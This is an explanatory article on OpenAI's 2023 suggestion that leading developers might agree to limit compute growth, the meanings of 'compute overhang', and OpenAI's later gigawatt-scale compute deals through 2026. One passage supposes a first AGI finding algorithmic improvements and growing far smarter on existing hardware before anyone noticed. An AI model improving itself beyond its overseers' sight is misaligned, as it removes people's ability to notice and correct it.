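# OpenAI's 2023 call to limit compute growth and its later compute expansion

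## What OpenAI wrote in 2023, and what a compute overhang is

OpenAI is the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2023, it used AGI to mean "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". On 24 February 2023, the company published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described how it planned to achieve that mission.

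Two passages of his statement concern compute, the processing power used to build and run AI models. In one he wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of the compute they use to create new models. In the other he gave a reason to think AGI would be safer if it arrived early, which was that less spare computing power would be available at that point. People in the field call this spare power a compute overhang. OpenAI has since ordered chips, data centres and electricity on a scale that few companies have attempted. Whether those orders are consistent with the two passages depends a good deal on what he meant.

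Developers measure compute in arithmetic operations, in chips or, for whole data centres, in gigawatts of electrical power. They use it for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, which takes thousands of chips working together, often for months. Much of this training uses large bodies of text. A later stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the good attempts. Inference means running the finished model, which happens whenever a customer types a question or an employee gives it a task. Training a large model takes far more chips at once than running a single copy of it. Most arguments about overhangs depend on the fact that broadly the same chips can do both jobs.

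### The sentence on limits

Most of the February statement is a case for gradualism. Altman thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop the development of AGI forever, and he wanted OpenAI to release successively stronger systems so that people could get used to them while the stakes were low. In a later paragraph, he called for independent audits of new systems before release, public standards for when a developer should halt a training run, and government insight into the largest runs. More tentatively, OpenAI thought developers might one day need an outside review before they begin to train a system, and that it might also become important "for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the rate of growth" of the compute behind new models.

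That sentence opens with "At some point", and Altman attached no date or event to it. He was a little firmer elsewhere in the document, in a paragraph about AGI that can speed up its own development, where he wrote that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures will likely be important". It is reasonable to suppose that he meant the limit on compute for the same late stage of development, though he did not connect the two.

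The blogger Scott Alexander criticized this vagueness in an early reply, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists asked as soon as climate change became a real threat. He asked whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which that happens, and whether anyone is sure it still lies ahead. Alexander also noted that OpenAI had been more definite in its Charter, where it promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter includes a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", whereas the sentence on compute has none. Alexander thought even the Charter left too much open and wanted firmer conditions fixed in advance. He still advised critics to thank OpenAI for what looked like commitments and to hold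 the company to them.

"The most advanced efforts" means the few leading developers, so Altman was not proposing a rule for university laboratories or start-ups. He did not say who would decide which companies belonged to the group.

The word "agree" means the limit would be a joint one. OpenAI did not promise to hold back its own compute while others went ahead, so expanding without an agreement would not break its word. The wording does imply that someone would propose an agreement when the time comes, but OpenAI did not specify there whether it would do so itself.

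OpenAI called for a limit on the "rate of growth" of compute, which is much weaker than a limit on the amount of compute. A developer that doubles its compute every year has 32 times as much after five years. Under an agreed ceiling of 50 per cent growth a year, it would have about 7.6 times as much. That is a real slowdown, but the developer would still be buying a great many chips.

The limit would apply to "compute used for creating new models". On a plain reading, this means research compute, which is all the compute used to make models, including final training runs and the experiments and failures that precede them. This reading excludes inference for customers, so a developer could in principle observe the limit and keep building data centres to serve its users. The boundary is unclear, since developers also run existing models to produce training material for new ones, and Altman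 did not say where he would draw it.

### The second statement, May 2023

Three months later, on 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which discusses systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought developing superintelligence called for some coordination among the leading developers and gave two examples. Major governments could set up a project that many of the existing efforts would join, or the developers "could collectively agree", backed by a new organisation, to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier", rather than growth in compute, to a certain figure per year.

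OpenAI wrote about limiting compute in February and about limiting capability in May. In the May proposal, compute was still something for inspectors to monitor. The three founders expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, with authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave some hope that the idea could work.

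Better algorithms raise capability without new chips, so a ceiling on capability would restrain progress that a ceiling on compute would not directly limit. Capability is also much harder to measure than compute. An inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter, but there is no agreed unit for how capable a model is, let alone for how much models have improved since last year. A ceiling on capability alone would also leave developers free to keep adding chips that they could not yet use fully.

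The May proposal was as conditional as the February one. OpenAI offered the yearly limit as one of "many ways" to coordinate, suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the future agency's requirements, and wanted no such regulation for models below a significant capability threshold. It did not favour a halt. It argued that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and more groups were trying to build it, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

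### Short timelines and slow takeoff

The February passage on overhang also uses the terms "timelines" and "takeoff". Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists. Takeoff is the period after that, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Writers differ on when takeoff starts. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy focuses on an earlier period, from AI that falls short of human level but already has a huge impact to human-level AI. Altman's passage concerns the time from the first AGI to its more powerful successors.

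Timelines can be short or long and takeoff slow or fast, which gives four combinations. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were "the safest quadrant in this two-by-two matrix". In a March 2023 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the examples of a takeoff that might begin next year or in 20 years, and might then last one year or ten (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). In each example, the time left before AI is far beyond human level is the wait until takeoff begins plus the length of the takeoff.

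| | Takeoff lasts ten years | Takeoff lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins in one year | 11 years | 2 years |
| Takeoff begins in 20 years | 30 years | 21 years |

The table makes Altman's preference look odd. Someone who simply wanted as much time as possible would choose long timelines and a slow takeoff, which give 30 years against 11. His choice makes sense only if that cell is hard to reach, and this is what he believed. "I think in the longer timelines, it's harder to have a slow takeoff", he told Fridman. The forum post *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* picks out this assumption that the two axes are linked, and finds no reason to accept it. The compute overhang was Altman's reason. Written out in full, the argument of the February passage needs five premises:

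1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because people have longer to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.
2. The more spare compute there is when AGI arrives, the faster takeoff is likely to be.
3. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more spare compute there will be.
4. Developers can coordinate more easily if AGI comes soon.
5. The benefits of a slower takeoff and easier coordination are worth more than the years of preparation that an early arrival costs.

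Altman stated the first and the fourth outright. He combined the second and third in the claim that short timelines are more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". He did not include the fifth in the passage, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

He didn't explain there why coordination would be easier early on, but the text just before it suggests that building AGI seemed to require so much compute that the world would know who was doing it. If chips get cheaper and better, more groups can afford to try, and some can do so quietly. The founders' remark in May about falling costs and a rising number of developers fits this explanation well.

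Alexander pressed hardest on the missing premise. Using Altman's example years, suppose a takeoff could begin in 20 years and last one year, or begin next year and last ten. Choosing the earlier takeoff gives up 19 years of preparation for nine more years of takeoff, so each added year would have to be worth slightly more than two of the earlier ones to justify the trade. That could be true, since researchers can learn things from a dangerous system that they cannot learn from a harmless one. But on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubted that hurrying would gain any time later. He wrote that OpenAI's lead had not lasted, because several rivals had comparable language models within months. The safety researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. One of them thought the case for acceleration had been sound five years earlier, when there was almost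 nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer was.

Someone can believe that a world with short timelines would be safest without trying to bring it about. The February passage states only the belief, and hedges it with "many of us think" and "seem". In the interview, Altman went further and described acting on it. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that short timelines with a slow takeoff was "the most likely good world", and that OpenAI optimised the company to have the most impact in that world and "to try to push for that kind of a world".

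The interview also matters because the passage appears to have been in a footnote, and a footnote reporting what many colleagues think is weak evidence of company doctrine. The interview is better evidence, because in it Altman, the chief executive, repeated the view a month later as a description of what the company was for. Copies that readers made in 2023 attach the footnote to his sentence about the need for society and developers to work out how to get AGI right, although at least one also prints the passage in the main text. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page has the footnote's marker but not its text. This is poor evidence that OpenAI withdrew the footnote, because software that saves web pages often loses notes, and in a copy from 20 March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the marker is a working link to the foot of the page. The correction OpenAI added at the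 top of the page on 28 October 2025 concerns only outdated information about the company's structure.

### Two meanings of compute overhang

Readers of the February statement disagreed about its claim that short timelines mean less overhang, because they understood "overhang" differently. Some could not make sense of the claim. Developers in early 2023 were spending far less on training than they could, so if AGI came soon, there would still be a lot of room to scale up, which these readers considered a large overhang. Others thought the claim was obvious, because if AGI came ten years later, chips would have improved so much that a small cluster could run it.

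In the older sense of the term, hardware piles up while software lags behind. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time somebody writes the software. Owners could then switch their machines to the new program, and the world would go from no powerful AI systems to a large number almost at once. Chips that are busy with other work count too, provided their owners can switch them over quickly. In what AI Impacts treats as the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still very expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

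The newer sense is about training. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, says that the term has no agreed definition and that the writer's friends gave different ones when asked. According to the post, the best candidate is the extent to which "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". The friends' most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because good enough methods would need very little hardware, so it is uninformative without knowing how good the methods are. A forecast depends on how much hardware a developer is using and how much more it could use if it wanted to.

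Suppose, for example, that the world has 1,000,000 suitable chips and the largest training run has used 50,000 of them. A developer that obtained all the chips could make its next run 20 times as large, and this 20-fold headroom is the overhang in the newer sense. If somebody then builds a powerful new system that needs 100 chips per copy, the same million chips can run 10,000 copies at once, which is the overhang in the older sense. Ten times as many chips could run 100,000 copies.

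Timelines matter when the largest training run also grows. Suppose AGI arrives some years later, when the world has 10 million chips and developers have become so eager that the largest run uses half of them.

| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable chips in the world | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Chips in the largest training run | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Room to scale up training | 20-fold | 2-fold |
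| Copies that can run, at 100 chips each | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The early arrival leaves a tenth as many copies ready to run and ten times as much room to enlarge the next training run. Short timelines therefore shrink the overhang in the older sense, as Altman wrote, but may enlarge it in the newer sense, depending on how fast developers raise the share of the world's chips used in a single run. If that share had stayed at one chip in 20, the headroom would be 20-fold in both columns. If chips had improved in the meantime so that a copy needed ten instead of 100, the late column would show 1,000,000 copies, further strengthening Altman's case.

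The example is too generous to the older sense in one respect, because it treats every suitable chip as available. In practice many companies own these chips, and most of those companies have customers to serve, so a developer can be sure only of its own machines. Those may still be plenty, since the cluster of 50,000 chips that trained the early system could run 500 copies of it the day training finished. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) put the number far higher, arguing that if a system similar to today's language models reaches AGI, its training hardware will be able to run millions of copies at the same time. devrandom used the AI Impacts definition. On this account an overhang can appear without any delay, since training a large model already requires enough chips to run many copies. An early AGI would have a smaller overhang than a late one, but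 the overhang could still be very large.

Some people have taken Altman to mean neither of these things. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed at OpenAI's reasoning without asking the company, and took the overhang to be undiscovered improvements in algorithms. Safety researchers would like a long interval between an AI somewhat smarter than any human, with an IQ of 200, and one with an IQ of 1000. If people do a lot of AI research now, they will find most of the easy improvements themselves, and the first AI can get smarter only with more compute, which takes time to assemble and is hard to hide. (A company that has just spent $100 million on computers cannot immediately spend $1 billion on bigger ones.) If people do little research, the AI could find those improvements itself and go from 200 to 1000 on its existing hardware before anyone noticed. A commenter under *Taboo “compute overhang”*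 proposed a similar "post-AGI" overhang, the gap between the first AGI and the better design that the same amount of training compute would support, and thought Altman might have meant this. Short timelines do not obviously reduce this kind of overhang. They reduce it only if AGI comes early because of more research, and an AGI that comes early because its builders spent heavily on chips may leave many improvements undiscovered.

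A capability overhang, by contrast, is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. It closes as people learn to use the models, regardless of how many chips there are.

Altman's words fit the older sense best. He was comparing an AGI that comes soon with one that comes late, and the stock of chips is what changes most reliably between the two dates. This reading assumes that chips accumulate at much the same pace whatever AI developers do, so that reaching AGI sooner means reaching it with fewer chips in existence. But if the stock grows because AI developers are ordering chips, a developer that hurries by buying more hardware adds to the stock that hurrying was supposed to keep small.

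## The computing capacity OpenAI has ordered since, and the reasons it gave

In 2023, when Altman wrote about limiting the growth of compute, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026). One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, so 0.2 gigawatts could power about 150,000. By April 2026, OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States alone, 50 times its 2023 capacity.

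### From the chip talks to Stargate

In early February 2024, less than a year after the February 2023 statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion for a project to make AI chips. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, noted that this was 13 times the value of all the chips sold worldwide in 2023. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and its report is evidence of what Altman hoped to raise, not of any purchase. In a short public reply, Altman neither confirmed nor corrected the number, but told critics that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletters about why the effort would fail.

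OpenAI announced the first formal plan on 21 January 2025. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in US data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The Japanese investment group SoftBank took charge of finances, and OpenAI took charge of operations. The database and cloud computing company Oracle and the investor MGX also put in equity.

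OpenAI soon began to use the name more loosely. Six months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described Stargate as the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. It also said that OpenAI had committed in January to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of capacity, but the January text announced only an intention and gave no figure in gigawatts. By the following spring, Stargate was a catch-all brand for everything OpenAI planned to build, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

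### Six suppliers in five months

Between July and November 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with six large suppliers. Some were contracts, and others were letters of intent or term sheets, which outline a deal that the companies still have to negotiate.

The first agreement, on 22 July 2025, was with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data centres in the United States. Two months later, OpenAI (2025) described the same agreement as "up to" 4.5 gigawatts and valued it at more than $300 billion over five years. It also named five new sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest. With the first Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, and some CoreWeave projects, these sites brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts.

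On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, beginning in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt went into service. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks.

On 6 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a firmer deal with Nvidia's rival AMD, a "definitive agreement" for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several generations. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares. That is about a tenth of the company, at one cent a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and AMD announce multibillion dollar partnership*. OpenAI earns the first part of the warrant when it deploys the first gigawatt and more as its purchases rise towards six, provided AMD's share price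 meets certain targets.

A week later, OpenAI (2025) and Broadcom, which helps other companies develop chips, announced 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. The two companies already had agreements on developing and supplying the chips. Broadcom was to install the racks that would hold them by the end of 2029, but the companies had signed only a term sheet for the racks.

OpenAI's second-largest contract with a single cloud provider, after Oracle's, is with Microsoft, its main backer since 2019. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as part of a new settlement between the companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. The companies did not publish the contract's length or its capacity in gigawatts, but SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*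 estimates the capacity at about 7 gigawatts. The settlement also includes the only limit on compute in any of these announcements, which applies to Microsoft. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay below certain compute thresholds, which are far larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025.

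On 3 November 2025, OpenAI committed $38 billion over seven years to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for the use of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (OpenAI, 2025). Amazon aimed to have all of them running before the end of 2026.

### New deals and cancellations in 2026

OpenAI kept signing deals at a similar pace in early 2026. According to headlines on the trade site Converge Digest, it signed a deal with the chipmaker Cerebras on 14 January for 0.75 gigawatts of inference capacity, and on 27 February it raised $110 billion in a round that came with 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, half the amount in the Nvidia letter of intent. The same day, OpenAI (2026) said it would add $100 billion over eight years to its agreement with Amazon and use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that to be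 paid only once certain conditions were met.

On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) described another change to its agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can now serve its products through any provider. Microsoft's summary does not mention the $250 billion purchase, so it is not evidence that the companies either cancelled or reaffirmed it.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its 2029 target of 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States. OpenAI had signed contracts for this capacity, Bloomberg reported, but most of the data centres did not yet exist. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had contracted 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, which was not one of Stargate's original partners.

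The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, accused OpenAI of reaching the goal by "completely changing the field on which they play". He has a point, because the plan in January 2025 was for one company, with named shareholders, to invest a sum of money in new buildings, whereas by April 2026 OpenAI was counting any American capacity it had secured from anyone. The contracts are still real, and who owns the buildings matters little to how much hardware OpenAI will control. But because the definition changed, reaching the goal early is poor evidence that construction was ahead of schedule.

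OpenAI also dropped or paused some projects. According to The Decoder, an expansion of the Stargate site in Texas did not go ahead, and OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs and abandoned a site in Norway. The Texas expansion is probably the "potential" 600 megawatts near Abilene that OpenAI had included in its plans the previous September. If so, the capacity it lost there was a fifth of the 3 gigawatts it had just contracted.

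In August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on its biggest single site, a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is building on the grounds of a former uranium plant. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy would own and run the campus, that the first 800 megawatts should open in 2028 and that construction should last through 2032. The 10 gigawatts in the headlines refer to the energy infrastructure. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that the computing equipment would use 8 gigawatts. The rest presumably goes to cooling and other overheads.

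The restructuring in Lilly's headline changed Nvidia's guarantee, not OpenAI's lease. Nvidia had discussed backing the whole project but guaranteed the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to cover the rest. The guarantee makes the lease less of a burden on OpenAI than its length suggests. Deutscher cites reports that if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy cannot find another tenant, Nvidia will cover the losses, up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold. With that backing, the campus may well be built even if OpenAI runs short of money.

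On 16 November 2026, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the first capacity should open in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. The agreement falls under OpenAI's 2025 deal with AMD.

| Date | Partner | Gigawatts | Dollars | Status when announced |
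|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | SoftBank, Oracle, MGX (Stargate) | None at first; later 10 | $500 billion over four years | Stated intention |
| July 2025 | Oracle | Up to 4.5 | Over $300 billion in five years | Agreement with a maximum size |
| September 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Letter of intent |
| October 2025 | AMD | 6 | Undisclosed | Binding agreement, in stages |
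| October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 | Undisclosed | Agreements to develop and supply chips; term sheet for racks |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Undisclosed; estimated at 7 | $250 billion | Binding contract |
| November 2025 | Amazon | Undisclosed | $38 billion over seven years | Binding agreement |
| January 2026 | Cerebras | 0.75 | Not in the headline | Multi-year deal |
| February 2026 | Amazon | About 2 | $100 billion more over eight years | Commitment under the existing agreement |
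| August 2026 | SB Energy | 8 of computing equipment | Undisclosed | Signed 20-year lease |
| November 2026 | TensorWave | 0.457 | Undisclosed | Six-year agreement within the AMD deal |

### Why the deals do not add up to a total

The table adds up to almost 49 gigawatts, excluding the Stargate row. OpenAI will get less than that from these deals, because several of them cover the same computers.

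An AI data centre needs a building with power, chips and a company to operate it, and OpenAI may announce a separate deal for each. At Abilene, for instance, Oracle runs the site and fills it with racks of Nvidia chips. The Ohio lease covers land, power and buildings, and Nvidia will be the only supplier of the AI hardware inside, so the same 8 gigawatts could count towards both SB Energy's row and some of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware explained at the time that OpenAI can take its AMD chips directly or through cloud companies, and it will receive 457 megawatts of them through one such company, TensorWave. Some of Broadcom's racks will also go into other companies' data centres.

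The dollar totals have the same problem, and they also cover different periods. By November 2025, OpenAI had made infrastructure commitments of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI, 2026 yılındaki odak noktasını açıkladı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Altman gave this total publicly and said it covered about eight years. The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for about $588 billion of it. OpenAI had not published prices for the chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and it had not concluded all of those deals, so much of the remaining $800 billion or so was probably an estimate.

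In April 2026, Victor Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, gave a figure of $600 billion through 2030 and noted that this was less than half of the original promise. The comparison exaggerates the cut because the two totals cover different periods. Altman's $1.4 trillion, spread evenly over eight years, would have been $175 billion a year. Spending $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 would average $120 billion a year, about a third less. Payments usually rise as sites open, so the original plan probably put less than an even share of the spending before 2030, and the true reduction may be smaller still.

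Later reports put the planned spending at $750 billion and $856 billion. If those figures also cover spending through 2030, the higher one is close to the $875 billion that OpenAI would have spent by then if it had spread the $1.4 trillion evenly. In that case, OpenAI had reversed most of the apparent cut in its plans.

The target of $600 billion also looks too low for the capacity OpenAI wants. In a memo that Bloomberg obtained in April and Tangermann quotes, OpenAI plans for 30 gigawatts by 2030, about 28 more than it had in 2025. At Stargate's original ratio of $50 billion per gigawatt, those 28 gigawatts would cost $1.4 trillion. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI mostly rents. Its partners pay for the buildings and chips upfront and recover the money over many years, so most of the rent on a data centre that opens in 2029 would fall due after 2030, when the $600 billion total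 stops.

The overhang argument depends on how many chips are installed when AGI arrives. The dollar figures measure what OpenAI expects to pay by some date, so they are a poor guide to that number.

### Capacity in operation

Friar gave the clearest account of how much compute OpenAI was actually using, and compared it with the company's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current sales).

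| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, in gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | About 1.9 |
| Growth on the year before | | 3-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Annual recurring revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | Over $20 billion |

Over the two years, compute grew 9.5-fold, an average factor of 3.1 a year. The first figure, 0.2 gigawatts, could have been rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, so the true average could be as low as 2.7 or as high as 3.6. Friar also did not specify whether the figures were annual averages or year-end levels. On any of these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grew far faster than the 50 per cent ceiling in the earlier example would have allowed.

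Gigawatts understate the growth because each new generation of chips does more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year, counting hardware improvements. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third that year if both estimates are right.

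The 2030 plan implies a slower growth rate. To go from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 30 in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow by about 74 per cent a year, or double every year to get there by the start of 2030. Construction would still speed up in absolute terms, from about 1.3 gigawatts added in 2025 to an average of 5.6 a year over the following five years. The growth rate would therefore fall sharply even without an agreement between developers, because nobody can keep tripling from a higher base for long. Any future agreement on the "rate of growth", the term Altman used in 2023, would have no effect unless it set a ceiling below the rate that developers were already heading for.

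Contracted capacity takes time to build. When OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed 10 gigawatts of contracted capacity, only one of Stargate's seven American sites, Abilene, was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates Abilene's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts and projects that all seven sites will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Some coverage confused signing contracts with building capacity. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* calls the 3 gigawatts of new contracts a "build-out", which would mean that OpenAI had built more capacity in three months than it was using in 2025.

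Electricity is one cause of the delay. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that the largest utility in Ohio temporarily stopped taking requests. Stargate's developers responded by building their own power plants. Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene site, applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt plant there five months before OpenAI announced Stargate. It bought turbines derived from jet engines because the standard kind could take up to seven years to arrive. Even so, Cleanview concluded that OpenAI's sites were slower and more expensive than those of its competitors. Tangermann cites reports that about half of the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation.

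How the delay affects the overhang argument depends on when AGI arrives. A contract signed in 2026 for a building that opens in 2028 provides no chips for an AGI that appears in 2027. If AGI takes until 2032, nearly everything in the table could be running by then, including the whole Ohio campus.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI has given several reasons for buying compute and has emphasised different ones to different audiences. When it launched Stargate in January 2025, it mainly emphasised national competition. The opening paragraph of the announcement is about American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, re-industrialisation and the national security of the United States and its allies. AGI comes up only near the end, where OpenAI and SoftBank call the project a critical step towards it. OpenAI returned to national competitiveness in its July and September updates on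 Stargate, but the theme is almost absent from its deals with chipmakers and cloud companies.

OpenAI's stated reasons for those deals are mostly research and wider access. It said the 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems would "train and run" its next models "on the path to deploying superintelligence". When it named the five new Stargate sites, Altman called compute "the key to ensuring everyone can benefit from AI" and to future breakthroughs. The announcements rarely separate the hardware for building models from the hardware for serving them. OpenAI expected to use the Amazon clusters for everything from answering ChatGPT users to training new models, and Abilene was being used for both within weeks of receiving its first racks.

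Customer demand became the leading reason in 2026. Friar argued that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that the company would have gained customers faster with more compute. Revenue and compute both roughly tripled each year, but this alone does not show that compute was holding back revenue. A company whose sales triple can also afford three times as much compute, and Friar herself described a loop in which revenue pays for the next round of hardware. She also said that usage sometimes runs ahead of capacity and capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, which means that OpenAI at times has more compute than its customers need.

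She also said that OpenAI limits its exposure by preferring partners' data centres to its own, writing flexibility into its contracts and committing money in stages as demand appears. This fits the table, where many of the largest figures are maximums or depend on later steps. It suggests that OpenAI could slow down without breaking many of its agreements.

By April OpenAI's language was more urgent. In the post on its 10-gigawatt target, it wrote, "The only responsible way to meet this demand is to build more compute, faster", as quoted by Quantum Zeitgeist. It was more open about rivalry in the memo that Bloomberg obtained that month, which compared OpenAI's 30 gigawatts with the seven or eight it expected its competitor Anthropic to have by the end of 2027. OpenAI concluded that its lead was "materially ahead and widening". Its own figure is for a date three years later than Anthropic's,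 which makes the lead look larger than a same-year comparison would.

By autumn 2026 OpenAI also had to justify its data centres to the people living near them. On 5 November it published promises to local communities. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, noted that these came two days after elections in which Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data-centre construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to restrict AI infrastructure. OpenAI repeated a January promise to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, and offered financial assurances to protect other customers if it cancelled or delayed a project. It also promised to use less power when grid demand was high, publish building plans and noise forecasts before construction, and stop asking local officials to sign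 non-disclosure agreements, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets.

OpenAI will set out the terms for each site in a document it calls a local compact, with yearly updates and a contact person for residents. It also asked lawmakers to make some of these rules compulsory for the whole industry. Those rules would limit how companies build data centres, but not how many they build or what they do with the chips.

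OpenAI did not mention a compute overhang or takeoff speed in ten documents it published about its compute between January 2025 and February 2026, from the launch of Stargate to the second Amazon deal. Altman's comment on the AMD deal comes closest to the 2023 argument. According to OpenAI, he welcomed chips that would let the company "accelerate progress" and bring advanced AI to everyone faster. In 2023 he had also favoured reaching advanced AI sooner, but in the AMD comment he did not say that this would make what follows slower or safer. Friar made practical adoption the priority for 2026, but that concerns the capability overhang, not the compute overhang.

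The argument's absence from the ten announcements is weak evidence that OpenAI had dropped it. Companies write announcements for investors, partners and politicians, and are unlikely to use them to discuss how AGI might get out of hand. But if OpenAI still believed that spare hardware makes AGI more dangerous, it had a reason to explain why tens of gigawatts of new hardware would not do so, and none of the announcements includes such an explanation.

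## The case that the expansion contradicts the overhang argument

The main safety objection to OpenAI's expansion predates most of its contracts. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks about a chip project costing up to $7 trillion. The next day, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared the project with the passage on compute overhang that Altman had published a year earlier, in an article titled *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1 per cent of it would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

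### Scarcity as the reason for haste

Lovely's argument runs as follows.

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.
2. Training the first human-level AI will probably take an unprecedented amount of compute, close to the limit of what the economy and current technology can supply.
3. If improving that AI takes more compute still, its developers will have to wait for new chips, and the wait will slow takeoff down.
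4. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful with time, so an AGI that comes early comes while they are scarce. This was OpenAI's reason for haste.
5. A project to make far more chips ends the scarcity sooner.
6. The project therefore takes away the condition that made an early AGI look safer.

The first and fourth steps are Altman's argument from 2023, and the second and third are Lovely's guesses at why he believed it. Those guesses fit the market at the time, when demand for AI chips exceeded supply and Elon Musk was complaining that the chips were harder to get than drugs.

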